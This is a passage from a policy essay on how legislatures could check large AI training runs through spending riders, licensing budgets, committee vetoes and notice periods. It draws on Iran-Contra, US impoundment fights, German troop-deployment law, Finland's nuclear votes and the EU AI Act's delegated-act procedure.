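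Congress capped the aid at $24 million for 1984. That spring, members learned that the CIA had helped to mine Nicaragua's harbours, and in October they passed a much stricter ban. It barred the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" from supporting the Contras' military operations, directly or indirectly. Reagan signed it because it was part of a spending law that kept much of the government open.

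Officials on the National Security Council staff, including Oliver North, then took over the Contras' supply operation. A White House lawyer advised them that the ban didn't cover the council because it was not an intelligence agency. According to the congressional committees that investigated in 1987, officials secretly raised $34 million for the Contras from other countries, nearly all from Saudi Arabia, and another $2.7 million from private donors. At least $3.8 million more came from the profits on the Iran arms sales. The total was well over the $24 million that Congress had allowed in its last year of military aid.

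The arrangement was exposed in October 1986, when Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of the supply planes and captured a crew member. By then Congress had changed its mind and agreed to give the Contras $100 million. The ban was formally in force for two years but did not stop the war. It did make the secret support arguably illegal, which is why its discovery became the worst scandal of Reagan's presidency.

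Since 1991 the president has had to state in any covert action finding whether outsiders will help pay for the operation. Officials must also hand any money they receive to the Treasury unless a law lets them keep it. Congress makes exceptions. The House Appropriations Committee's bill, for example, would let the Pentagon accept foreign contributions to its fund for fighting Islamic State. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the Pentagon accepted $130 million from an anonymous donor towards soldiers' pay, citing its general authority to take gifts.

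North had to approach foreign governments because few private donors could pay for a war. A president who was refused money for a training run could find help more easily, because a single company could offer him the computing power or train the model itself for a token price. The company might regard this as a cheap way to win his favour. To prevent this, a rider would have to forbid agencies from accepting, using or helping to design such a model, as well as from paying for it.

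### Spending disputes since 2025

Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who does not want to spend money that Congress has appropriated can ask Congress to cancel the funding, and may withhold it for 45 days while Congress considers the request. Between May and August 2025, the Government Accountability Office found that the second Trump administration had broken the Act by withholding funds for electric car chargers, libraries and museums, preschool education and medical research. The White House rejected the findings, which are not binding.

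In late August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The Impoundment Control Act lets a president withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers such a request, and the financial year was so close to its end that much of the money would expire before then. The GAO had already called this tactic illegal. A federal judge ordered the administration to spend $4 billion of the money, but on 26 September the Supreme Court suspended his order, with three justices dissenting. The majority thought the government had made a good enough case, at that early stage, that the Act did not let aid groups sue. The Act does let the head of the GAO sue, but Gene Dodaro, who held the post until December 2025, never did.

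The disputes have continued. Two advocacy groups estimate that the administration had disrupted $177 billion in federal funding by September 2026, according to FedScoop. House Democrats plan to respond with spending laws that give agencies less discretion.

These disputes mainly concern Congress's power to make the executive spend. If Congress funded inspectors for AI training, a president who disliked inspections could withhold their budget, and the developers who benefited would have no reason to complain. Congress's power to forbid spending has held up better, but it has also weakened. In October 2025, besides taking the donor's money, the administration paid soldiers with several billion dollars left over from the Pentagon's research accounts. Hardly anyone in Congress wanted soldiers to go unpaid, so nobody fought hard to stop it. But an administration could use the same reasoning to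 spend money meant for aircraft on chips.

If the administration did that, it is unclear who could sue. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the House could sue over the border wall transfers without the Senate, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling after President Biden stopped the construction. The new Democratic House could try again in 2027, but a lawsuit would probably take longer than a training run.

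### The Pentagon's $46 billion request

In April 2026 the administration asked for money for government-owned AI infrastructure large enough to support frontier training. MeriTalk puts the request at $46 billion. A large part of it appears to be for the "AI Arsenal", for which the Pentagon planned $29.5 billion in 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The plan was to build data centres secure enough for classified work at several sites and fill them with the latest AI chips.

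Officials presented the plan as a way to meet the military's general need for computing power, not as a project to train a frontier model. But the full request might buy about a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity, which industry estimates price at about $35 billion to $60 billion, including chips. A gigawatt is several times the power that a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips needs. A president who wanted a model loyal to himself could have cleared staff train it there, out of public view.

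The money was part of a $350 billion package that the administration wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a budget bill by simple majority. At least one of the AI lines depended entirely on this package, because the regular budget contained nothing for it, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*.

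Republican appropriators disliked the plan from the start. In June the House committee approved its own defence bill by 34 to 27 and called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated" (MeriTalk, *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*). In July House Republicans proposed a smaller package with $60 billion for defence. The House adopted the budget resolution for it by two votes, but the Senate did not vote before the midterm elections (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*).

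In November the Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the package into its regular defence bill. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* shows that about $56 billion of this was for munitions contracts, missile defence and F-35 fighters. The rest probably did not all go to AI infrastructure, because the committee also moved money for drones, but even if it had, it would have covered less than a third of the request.

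That left reconciliation as the remaining option before Democrats took over in January. *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reported on 19 November that House Republicans thought the $350 billion could not pass without matching spending cuts. CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass* reported that John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, would say only that passage in the Senate was an "open question".

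Without having to override a veto, Congress had kept the government, at least for the moment, from buying a frontier-scale computing site. But the objections were about debt, budget procedure and an unpopular war, and hardly at all about the dangers of AI. Congress could easily approve money for the same data centres in a year when members worried less about the deficit.

The timing of the AI money also mattered, because an outgoing majority can pay for years of computing in advance. Congress put $156.2 billion for defence into the 2025 reconciliation law (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Funding in the 2025 Reconciliation Law*, 2025), and most of it stays available until September 2029. Almost a year after the law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of it (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*). Had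 the AI money passed on the same terms, the new Democratic majority could have taken it back only through a law that Trump could veto. The atomic committee's Republicans also used an outgoing majority this way when they waived the waiting period for a power contract after losing the 1954 election.

The package also included an investment fund that could avoid future funding votes. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $1 billion to start the fund, which could invest in AI hardware, among other things. Its proceeds and returns would then finance it, and the department does not expect to ask Congress for more money.

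Refusing the package might not stop the programme either. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has suggested that without the money the department might give up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. If it tried to fund data centres this way, it would have to ask the committees, and lawyers could argue over whether Congress had "denied" the project or had failed to vote on it. A rider that forbade the data centres by name would prevent that dispute.

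### Contractors, laboratories and federal land

Congress has less control when a company trains the model and the government is one of its customers. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it awarded similar contracts to Anthropic, Google and xAI. Congress could forbid the Pentagon from paying for a particular model, but the company could still train it and sell it to other customers.

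A condition on federal contracts can restrict what a company does outside those contracts. Since 2020 a federal law has barred agencies from contracting with most companies that use certain Huawei equipment, even in parts of the business unrelated to government work. Congress could forbid agencies to buy from any developer that starts a training run above a compute threshold without giving notice and waiting 30 days. Amazon, Google and Microsoft might comply because they have large federal cloud businesses, but a developer that expected its next model to be worth far more than its federal sales would have little reason to do so.

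The condition would also need to be general. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down as a bill of attainder a rider that cut off the salaries of three named federal employees whom Congress suspected of subversion. Congress has more freedom when it names an organisation. In 2010 an appeals court upheld riders that denied federal money to ACORN, a network of community groups, because the judges did not consider the loss of funding a punishment.

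The national laboratories are an intermediate case. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced that Nvidia and Oracle would help build a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory. Such a machine could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks. Congress pays for the laboratory's staff and operations, so a rider could forbid such a run there. But the companies were also to invest in the project, and the more they contribute, the easier it would be for them to do the work elsewhere.

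Congress could also make a developer accept notice and inspection of training runs in return for a lease on federal land. Such a lease would appeal most to developers that can't find enough power and land elsewhere. The administration has offered sites at laboratories and military bases for private data centres. House appropriators added language to their defence bill requiring scrutiny of data centres on bases, as Picon (2026) reported in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*. The Pentagon lobbied against restrictions on data centres and AI that the House was considering for the bill, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *Congressional Restrictions Would Limit AI Development, Pentagon Claims* (2026).

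### Private runs and the licensing agency's budget

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures Tom's Hardware published after the companies' first-quarter results. The total is about 16 times the Pentagon's AI infrastructure request, though much of it is for running models rather than training them. Congress can't stop these companies from training models by refusing them money they don't need. That is true even when a company trains a model to please the president, unless the government pays for the training.

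If a law made large training runs illegal without a licence, Congress could block them by refusing to pay the staff who issue licences. It already controls some private research in this way. Since December 2015 a rider has barred the Food and Drug Administration from spending money to consider applications for clinical research on embryos with heritable genetic changes. Such research needs the agency's permission, so no American company can lawfully begin it, whoever funds it.

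An applicant can do little about such a rider, as a gun law shows. People convicted of serious crimes may not own guns, but the law lets them ask the government for an exception. From 1992 Congress barred the federal firearms bureau from spending money on individuals' requests, so the bureau returned them unprocessed. In *United States v. Bean* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a court could not review such a request because the bureau had not actually denied it. Courts might likewise be unable to help an AI developer whose application was never processed.

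A rider of this kind could therefore block all private runs above a chosen size, and *Chadha* would not prevent this, because a rider is an ordinary law. If Congress funded the agency year by year, either chamber could achieve the same result by refusing to renew its budget. Refusing money stops safe runs along with dangerous ones, and it is too slow to use against a run that already has a licence. Congress could protect the agency from budget fights by funding it permanently through fees from developers, which the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on the consumer finance bureau appears to allow. But Congress would then lose the power to stop runs by withholding the agency's budget.

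The wording of the rider would matter too. In March 2025 the Justice Department moved the power to restore gun rights from the firearms bureau to an office that the firearms rider did not mention, and began approving applications within weeks.

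## European parliaments that can block a government decision

The US Supreme Court rejected legislative vetoes in *Chadha* because of the American procedure for making laws, but European constitutions often allow them. In Germany, the government needs parliament's consent to send armed troops abroad. In Finland, parliament can reject an individual company's nuclear plant under a law due to expire at the end of 2026. Either the European Parliament or the EU's member governments can stop the European Commission from changing the compute threshold in the AI Act. However, all these powers belong to full chambers or to governments. When the German parliament tried to transfer one of its powers to a panel of nine members, the constitutional court blocked nearly all of the transfer.

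### Consent to German troop deployments

In 1992 and 1993 Germany sent ships to the Adriatic to monitor an embargo on Yugoslavia, air crews to help enforce a no-fly zone over Bosnia, and troops to Somalia. The opposition Social Democrats challenged these missions in the Federal Constitutional Court, as did the Free Democrats, who were part of the governing coalition. On 12 July 1994 the court ruled that Germany could take part in such missions, but only with the consent of the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, normally given in advance.

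The judges inferred this rule from several articles of the constitution on defence and from a German tradition, dating from 1918, that parliament decides on war and peace. Consent requires a simple majority in the Bundestag. The chamber that represents the state governments does not vote on the resolution, and the president does not sign it. The Bundestag can refuse a deployment but can't order one that the government does not want.

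A 2005 law set out the procedure. Langenfeld writes in *Das neue Gesetz über die parlamentarische Beteiligung* that it filled in details the 1994 ruling had left open and made a vote of the full chamber the general rule. The government's request must state the mission, area, legal basis, maximum number of soldiers, duration and cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but not amend it. Once it has agreed, commanders don't need further approval for each operation within those limits.

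Parliamentary approval usually takes a week or more, but it can come much faster. After the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, France asked its EU partners for military help against Islamic State. The German cabinet agreed on 1 December to send up to 1,200 soldiers, along with reconnaissance planes and a frigate. The Bundestag debated the request the next day and approved it on 4 December by 445 votes to 146. A chamber of more than 600 members can evidently decide within four days if its leaders want it to, but haste may make the decision worse. Opposition members complained that they had not had enough time to examine the request.

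Minor missions follow a simplified procedure. The Act, *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2005), gives examples such as a reconnaissance team that carries weapons only for self-defence, or individual soldiers on exchange with allied forces. The government sends its request to all members and has the Bundestag's consent after seven days unless a party group or 5% of the members ask for a full debate. A small minority can therefore force a vote, but it can't stop the mission by itself.

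In an emergency, the German government can send soldiers before the Bundestag consents, but it must ask for consent as soon as possible and end the mission if the Bundestag refuses. The same applies to rescues in which a public debate would endanger the people awaiting help. German soldiers began flying people out of Kabul on 16 August 2021, the day after the Taliban took the city. The Bundestag approved the operation on 25 August, with only nine members against. The last German evacuation flights left the next day, so a refusal would have changed very little.

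Some military operations end before parliament can vote on them. In February 2011, two German military planes carrying armed soldiers evacuated 132 people from the Libyan desert in a single day. The government never asked the Bundestag for consent, and the Greens sued. In 2015 the constitutional court ruled that this had been an armed deployment, but that the Bundestag did not have to vote on a mission that was already over. The government only had to inform it promptly and fully.

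Governments have also avoided a vote by denying that a mission was a deployment. In early 2003, as the Iraq war began, German crews flew on NATO surveillance planes over Turkey. The government called the flights routine, and the constitutional court rejected the Free Democrats' request for an urgent order requiring a vote. In 2008, after the mission had ended, the court ruled that the government should have asked for parliament's consent, which settled the law for later missions.

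### The nine-member panel for euro rescues

During the euro crisis, the Bundestag tried letting a small committee decide for it. In 2010 the euro countries had created the European Financial Stability Facility, a rescue fund that borrowed on the financial markets and lent to members in difficulty. In 2011 they agreed to give it faster tools, which allowed it to offer precautionary credit lines, lend money for bank rescues, and buy government bonds on the secondary market, from investors who already held them. Germany raised its guarantees for the fund to about €211 billion.

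The German law that put this into effect required Germany's representative in the fund to vote against a rescue measure unless the Bundestag had agreed to it. In urgent or secret cases, a panel drawn from the 41-member budget committee would decide in the Bundestag's place. The panel had to be as small as possible while giving every party group a seat and preserving their relative strengths, which meant nine members.

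The law presumed that the new tools were urgent or secret, and the government could claim the same for most other measures. A majority of the panel could reject that claim and send the case to a larger body. In especially secret cases, the government had to inform only the panel.

On 26 October 2011 the Bundestag unanimously elected the panel's nine members. The next day Peter Danckert and Swen Schulz, two Social Democrats who were not on the panel, applied to the constitutional court. The same day, the court barred the panel from acting until it reached a full decision in the case.

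The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 28 February 2012* (2012) records the government's argument that a large committee would move too slowly, because members could not freely copy classified papers or discuss them by telephone. The government pointed out that yields on Italian bonds had once risen by almost one percentage point in a day. It also thought that even the budget committee could hardly keep such a measure secret.

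Danckert and Schulz replied that every member represents the whole people and has an equal right to speak, vote and receive information. The panel took these rights away from 611 of the 620 members. Five people might decide on enormous sums if the other four were absent. Only a majority of the panel could return a case to the full chamber, so the opposition could not force a wider debate.

### What the constitutional court allowed

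The judges unanimously sided with Danckert and Schulz on most points. They started from the principle that the Bundestag acts through all its members. It may exclude some members from a budget decision only to protect another interest of constitutional rank, and no further than strictly necessary. Parliament's ability to function is such an interest, so urgency and secrecy can in principle justify a small committee, though a smaller committee requires stronger reasons.

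Urgency did not justify the panel for any of the fund's tools. To rely on urgency, the government would have had to show that a measure would fail if the full chamber dealt with it, that the panel had to be so small, and that the fund would act immediately after the vote. But each measure required considerable preparation by the fund and the country asking for help, which left time for a larger body to meet.

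The judges also doubted that a tiny panel would be quicker. Its members had no substitutes, so a few absences could leave it unable to decide. The budget committee had a substitute for each of its 41 members and could meet at short notice with only 21 present. A small committee designed to react quickly to AI developments could have the same problem, since eight or nine busy politicians may be harder to assemble than their number suggests.

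The judges accepted the secrecy argument for one tool, buying bonds on the secondary market. The Bundestag's ordinary rules on classified documents bind every member, and breaking them is an offence. The judges considered those rules adequate for most secrets, but not where the Bundestag also had to hide the fact that it was deliberating. They accepted the finance minister's evidence that bond purchases were such a case, because a purchase would fail if the plan became known. Traders who heard of it could buy the bonds first and drive up the price.

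The same reasoning did not apply to credit lines or bank rescues. A country had to apply for a credit line, and the public would usually learn about the application. A loan for banks was available only after private investors and the country's own government had failed to provide the money. The court therefore limited the panel to secondary-market purchases and rejected the presumption that all the new tools were urgent or secret.

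It attached two conditions even to this narrow power. First, the panel had to match the full chamber's party balance as closely as possible, which the Bundestag had failed to ensure. A strict calculation gave the Christian Democrats four seats and the Free Democrats one, but the Bundestag had elected three Christian Democrats and two Free Democrats. Second, once the need for secrecy had passed, the government had to tell the whole Bundestag, without being asked, that the panel had dealt with a case and why.

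When Germany joined the rescue fund's permanent successor later in 2012, the Bundestag kept a small panel to approve secondary-market bond purchases. Neither fund has made such a purchase, so the panel has apparently never had to approve anything. Its record therefore does not show whether nine legislators would have kept a planned purchase secret or judged it well.

The judgment leaves much more room for committees than American case law does. The US Supreme Court would reject a committee veto whatever the reasons for it, whereas the German judges asked whether a particular secret required such a small group. A training run would probably not justify one, because a developer can carry on with a run after the public learns that legislators are considering it, and ordinary secrecy rules could protect the test results. The judges seemed much more comfortable with the budget committee, so a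 committee of around 40 with substitutes might be lawful.

This is only a guess, because the case concerned the budget, for which the German constitution gives parliament special responsibility. The judges explicitly left open how far the Bundestag can delegate other decisions.

### Who gets a seat on a secret committee

The German majority has not always matched the party balance when intelligence secrets were involved, though doing so seems like good protection against capture. In the 1980s the other parties kept the Greens, then new to parliament, off the small body that approved the spy agencies' budgets in secret. The Federal Constitutional Court allowed this in 1986, over two dissents. In 2012 the court cited that case as an example of secrecy that justified a small body, since details of the agencies' spending could reveal their operations and put people in danger.

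The Parliamentary Control Panel, which supervises the same agencies today, has a similar problem. Each candidate needs the votes of a majority of all Bundestag members. In 2025 the Bundestag declined to elect candidates from the far-right AfD, the largest opposition party, or from the Left. Many members had a serious reason to reject the AfD, which they regard as a security risk with links to Russia. But a government that wanted to avoid scrutiny could give a similar reason for excluding any awkward opponent. A House Speaker could exclude American minority members in the same way, but the Speaker can decide alone, while exclusion in Germany takes an open breach with several parties.

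### Finland's votes on single nuclear plants

The German powers concern the state's own soldiers and money. Finland's parliament has decided on individual company projects, which is much closer to a veto over a private training run.

Under Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, a company that wanted to build a reactor first had to ask the government for a "decision-in-principle" that the plant was in line with the overall good of society. The government could approve the plant only if the local municipality agreed and the nuclear safety authority's preliminary assessment found no obstacle. Parliament could then uphold or overturn the approval but not amend it, and it had no vote on projects the government refused.

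Members had to weigh the country's need for electricity, the suitability of the site, the effect on the environment and the arrangements for fuel and waste. They were not asked to check the engineering. The company still needed construction and operating licences later, after the safety authority had studied the design in detail.

| Date of vote | Project | Time since the government's decision | Result |
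|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 1993 | A fifth Finnish reactor | 7 months | Rejected, 107 to 90 |
| 24 May 2002 | A third reactor at Olkiluoto, for the power company TVO | 4 months | Approved, 107 to 92 |
| 1 July 2010 | A fourth reactor at Olkiluoto, and a first plant for a new company, Fennovoima | 8 weeks | Both approved, 120 to 72 and 121 to 71 |
| 5 December 2014 | Fennovoima's revised plan | 11 weeks | Approved, 115 to 74 |

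The times in the table leave out the government's own review. From application to final vote, the earlier projects took roughly a year and a half to more than two years, and Fennovoima's revised plan took nine months. Such a delay is bearable for a reactor, which takes a decade to build and then runs for decades, but AI companies release new models every few months and would find it very hard to accept.

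In 1993 parliament vetoed the fifth reactor, which the centre-right cabinet had supported, after enough members of the governing parties joined the opposition. Most parties let their members vote freely on nuclear power, so a defeat did not threaten the government's survival. The anti-nuclear Greens left the government after the 2002 and 2014 decisions, and the coalition continued without them both times.

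Fennovoima's project needed a second vote because the company had chosen a supplier not named in its original application. The new supplier, the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom, also took a stake in the project, and the government judged that these changes required fresh approval. Russia had annexed Crimea by the time parliament voted, and critics warned against depending on Russia, but members approved the plan. Fennovoima cancelled the contract in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

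The episode reflects poorly on parliament's judgement, but the rule behind it was sensible. A committee that approved a training run based on one plan would want to review it again if the developer doubled the computing power or brought in a foreign investor.

Of the three reactors that parliament approved, only the one approved in 2002 has been built, and it did not start regular production until 2023. TVO let its permission for another lapse. Parliament's consent was therefore only one of several obstacles to these projects, though the 1993 vote shows that parliament could refuse it.

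### Finland gives the power up

Finland is about to end this arrangement. Parliament passed a new Nuclear Energy Act by 126 votes to 61 on 17 June 2026, according to its minutes, *Pöytäkirjan asiakohta PTK 69/2026 vp* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Finland looks to reform nuclear energy legislation* gives 1 January 2027 as the intended start date.

The government will then make the decision-in-principle alone, except for plants with a heat output of up to 50 megawatts, which a ministry will decide on. The government will send its decisions to parliament as a report, which members can debate but not overturn. The Finnish constitution also rules out a confidence vote on such a report, although members can force one through a separate procedure. Helsinki Times' *Government to decide on nuclear projects under new law* described the draft as the end of decades of parliamentary control.

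Supporters of the change wanted to attract investors. The report of the Finnish Parliament's economic affairs committee, *Betänkande EkUB 21/2026 rd* (2026), argues that developers need a predictable process with less risk at the start, especially for small reactors that factories could produce in series. It adds that parliament will still set the general conditions for nuclear power by law. The constitutional law committee saw no conflict with the constitution.

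A majority of legislators thus decided that they should write the rules and leave individual projects to the executive. Darrell Issa took much the same view of American chip exports when he said that Congress was not a good regulator. The view was easier to hold in Finland because nuclear power, unlike frontier AI, now has broad support there and an experienced safety authority that examines each plant.

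The Greens wanted parliament to keep its say over large reactors and the government to decide on small ones. Oras Tynkkynen, a Green member, argued that projects with such lasting effects need democratic backing and public acceptance (Finnish Parliament, *Punkt i protokollet PR 64/2026 rd*, 2026). Jani Kokko, a Social Democrat, also thought large projects needed more parliamentary support, though he welcomed the reform overall.

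The 61 votes against the Act don't show how many members wanted to keep the veto, because part of the opposition was angry that the government had tied the reform to a separate bill to lift Finland's ban on nuclear weapons. The changes the Social Democrats proposed in the debate were about keeping that ban, not about who decides on power plants.

Municipalities will keep their own veto. A nuclear plant needs a local land-use plan, which only the municipality can adopt, so a town council can still stop a reactor on its territory. A data centre for AI training usually needs local planning permission too, but a council can block only the building and would have no say over which models a company trains there.

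Estonia moved in the opposite direction in the same month. Its parliament passed a nuclear law by 63 votes to 10, after adding a requirement that parliament approve any decision to build a plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Estonia's Parliament passes new nuclear energy law*. Estonia has never had a nuclear power station. Legislators may be keener to hold a veto over a technology when it is new to their country, and become more willing to give it up as the technology becomes routine.

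### A veto over the AI Act's compute threshold

Of these powers, only the European Union's already applies to AI, and it covers a rule rather than a training run. Under the AI Act, developers don't need permission to train a model. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, or of learning that they will reach it. Their extra duties then include testing the model for serious risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft.

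Article 51 lets the Commission, the EU's executive, change this threshold through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers granted by a law. The Commission must first consult experts chosen by the member states. It then adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and to the Council, where ministers from the member governments vote.

Under *Chapter XI* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a change the European Commission makes by delegated act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months, and the change can take effect sooner if both say they will not object. This closely resembles the one-chamber veto that the US Supreme Court struck down in *Chadha*.

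The European Parliament can block a delegated act of the Commission only if a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720, vote to object, so every absence or abstention helps the Commission. One of the Parliament's committees can propose an objection, but only the full chamber can adopt it. In July 2022, an objection to a delegated act that classed some gas and nuclear projects as sustainable investments failed because it received 278 votes and needed 353. In January 2017, the Parliament voted 393 to 67 to block the Commission's list of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Many members considered the list too short.

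The Commission does not appear to have used this power to change the compute threshold, so neither body has had anything to object to. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^27, for example, many models would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, and the Parliament could block the change without any government's consent. But if both bodies were too busy or divided to object, the change would take effect, whereas under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the US Senate it would not.

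The Council's power to object might protect companies more than the public. In late 2023, during the AI Act negotiations, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, and critics accused them of shielding national developers such as France's Mistral. If the Commission tried to lower the threshold to cover smaller but equally capable models, governments with similar worries might try to stop it, though an objection in the Council needs far more than three countries.

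The Parliament and the Council can also take back the Commission's whole power to adopt delegated acts. According to the European Commission's *Article 97* (2026), a summary of the law as it stood in July 2026, the Commission holds this power for renewable five-year periods. Either body can oppose a renewal or revoke the power at any time, as the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 97* confirms. Delegated acts already in force stay valid. Congress has no such option, as Justice Gorsuch complained in the tariff case.

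Three to six months would be far too long for a decision on a training run, which could finish before the deadline. It is reasonable for a general rule, and members can take advice in public because they are discussing a number rather than a company's secrets.

### Governments that control their parliaments

American legislators tend to be lenient with a president of their own party. In a parliamentary system the connection is closer, because the government normally survives only while a majority of legislators supports it. Ministers often come from parliament, so members who want to become ministers have a strong reason to be loyal. Giving the majority a veto may therefore mean giving it to the government's allies.

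The German Bundestag has never rejected a government's request to send troops. It came closest in November 2001, when Chancellor Gerhard Schröder wanted to send up to 3,900 soldiers to join the American campaign against terrorism after the September 11 attacks. The main opposition parties supported the mission, so it would have passed easily. But some members of Schröder's own coalition objected, and he wanted to show that he had a majority without the opposition.

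Schröder therefore combined the request with a vote of confidence in his government. Most opposition members then voted against a deployment they favoured, while several coalition members backed it despite their objections. He won with 336 votes, two more than he needed. A prime minister who badly wanted a dangerous AI model could likewise make the vote on it a vote of confidence.

The consent rule may still have an effect despite such a record, because German ministers sound out the party groups before they make a request and may drop or limit a mission that would meet opposition. Nobody can count the deployments that never reached a vote. Coalition partners can also resist, as the Free Democrats did when they took their own government to court in 1993.

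The right to sue gives the parliamentary minority in Germany some independence from the majority, despite its lack of votes. A party group can sue to defend the rights of the whole Bundestag, and single members can sue to defend their own. Danckert and Schulz stopped the euro panel within a day, although every party group had supported the election of its members. American judges, by contrast, often dismiss lawsuits by individual members of Congress for lack of standing. A European legislature with a veto over AI training could let a minority demand information, a public debate or court review, while leaving the final decision to the majority.

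Governments with a parliamentary majority do sometimes lose votes. In August 2013 Prime Minister David Cameron asked the British House of Commons to support military action in Syria in principle, after a chemical attack on civilians. He lost by 285 votes to 272 because 39 members of the governing parties voted against him, and he gave up the plan. Only custom required him to ask, however. In April 2018 his successor, Theresa May, ordered air strikes on Syrian targets without a vote, so members had no chance to block the strikes and could only debate them afterwards.

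The European Parliament elects the Commission's president, but the Commission doesn't fall if it loses an ordinary vote, and it can't call an early election. Members of the groups that support the Commission can therefore object to a delegated act with little political risk. That probably makes the European Parliament a more independent check than most national parliaments, although it has no control over troops, spy agencies or the police.

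In Denmark, a parliamentary committee can block the negotiating position of a government that has no majority. Before Danish ministers negotiate an important EU law in Brussels, they present their position to the parliament's 17-member European Affairs Committee. They can go ahead unless parties holding a majority of seats in the full chamber object. Committee members vote on behalf of their whole parties, so a small committee can represent parliament without changing the balance between parties.

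The Danish constitution does not require this arrangement, and no court would enforce it. It has lasted since 1973 largely because most Danish governments have been minority governments, which the other parties could remove if ministers ignored the committee.

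## A committee veto applied to one training run

Congress could write several kinds of law to give legislators a say over large training runs. Their differences are easiest to see if each applies to the same hypothetical run.

### The run and the cost of waiting

Suppose an American company plans a run of 5 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips like Nvidia's H100. At 40% of maximum speed, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second. The run passes 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, on day 3, passes 10^26 on day 29, and finishes on day 145.

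Real runs have reached this scale. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips at one site in Texas to build GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). With Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the hypothetical run would take about ten weeks and pass 10^26 operations after two.

If the law required notice only when a run passed 10^26, legislators would hear nothing until day 29. By then the company would have done a fifth of the work and saved a copy of a powerful model. The law should therefore require notice before the start, based on the planned size of the run.

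Waiting is expensive if the chips stand idle. Renting an H100 cost $2.82 an hour in 2026, according to the index described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. At that price, 100,000 idle chips cost $6.8 million a day, or about $203 million over a 30-day wait. Renting them for the whole run would cost about $980 million, so the wait adds roughly a fifth to the rental cost.

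Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports median prices in November 2026 of $1.60 an hour for a group of chips that includes the H100 and $5.45 for the newest chips. At those prices, the wait would cost between $115 million and $392 million. All these cost estimates assume that the chips sit idle during the wait. A company could avoid most of the cost by giving notice while it was still building the cluster, or by using the chips to serve customers in the meantime, but it would still risk a competitor finishing first.

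### How many runs a committee would review

In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI forecast about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. That is an average of 68 new models a year, or more than one a week. The average is 17 a year in Epoch's cautious scenario and about 150 in its aggressive one.

An American committee would see fewer cases than this because the forecast covers the whole world. But Epoch AI counts only notable models that companies have made public, and it does not separately count later versions made by training the same model further. A threshold of 10^25 would add cases.

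A committee with 68 cases a year would probably leave most of them to its staff, much as the House left Chadha's deportation to a subcommittee chair. Congress could reduce the number of cases by raising the threshold as the largest run grows. Epoch expects only about 11 models in 2030 to use more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest, though its scenarios range from 3 to 56. A committee could study 11 runs a year properly. But smaller runs would escape review even as better training methods made them more dangerous.

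### Four timetables

Before any large training run, Congress could require secret notice to eight of its leaders, a 30-day wait in which it could pass a joint resolution of disapproval, or a joint resolution of approval. It could also try to give a committee one of several digital keys that the chips would need to work. No law sets the timetables below, though some of the intervals come from the rules on arms sales.

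| Design | Before the start | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| Secret notice | Two days before, the company sends the eight leaders a written plan | The leaders can ask for briefings and object |
| 30-day wait and disapproval | The company notifies Congress 30 days before. Both chambers must pass a resolution by about 12 days before, so that the president can sign or veto it and they can vote to override | Congress needs a new law to stop the run |
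| Approval | The company applies about 90 days before. An agency reports to Congress, both chambers vote and the president signs | The company must keep to any conditions in the resolution |
| Committee key | The company requests a licence 30 days before. Every keyholder must sign by the start | The keyholders must sign again on about days 29, 58, 87 and 116 |

The designs differ most when the president wants the run to go ahead. President Trump has given little sign that he would welcome a check. According to The Straits Times, he wrote on 14 September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

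Secret notice would give the eight leaders nearly five months to object, but they could not legally stop the run. A company with the president's support would have little reason to heed their objections.

During the 30-day wait, Congress could block the run only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so the company would almost certainly start on time. Members would still have a month to demand test results and question the company in public. If the law kept the fast-track procedure available after the run began, they could also pass a resolution in response to something they learned on day 60, although the president could veto that one too.

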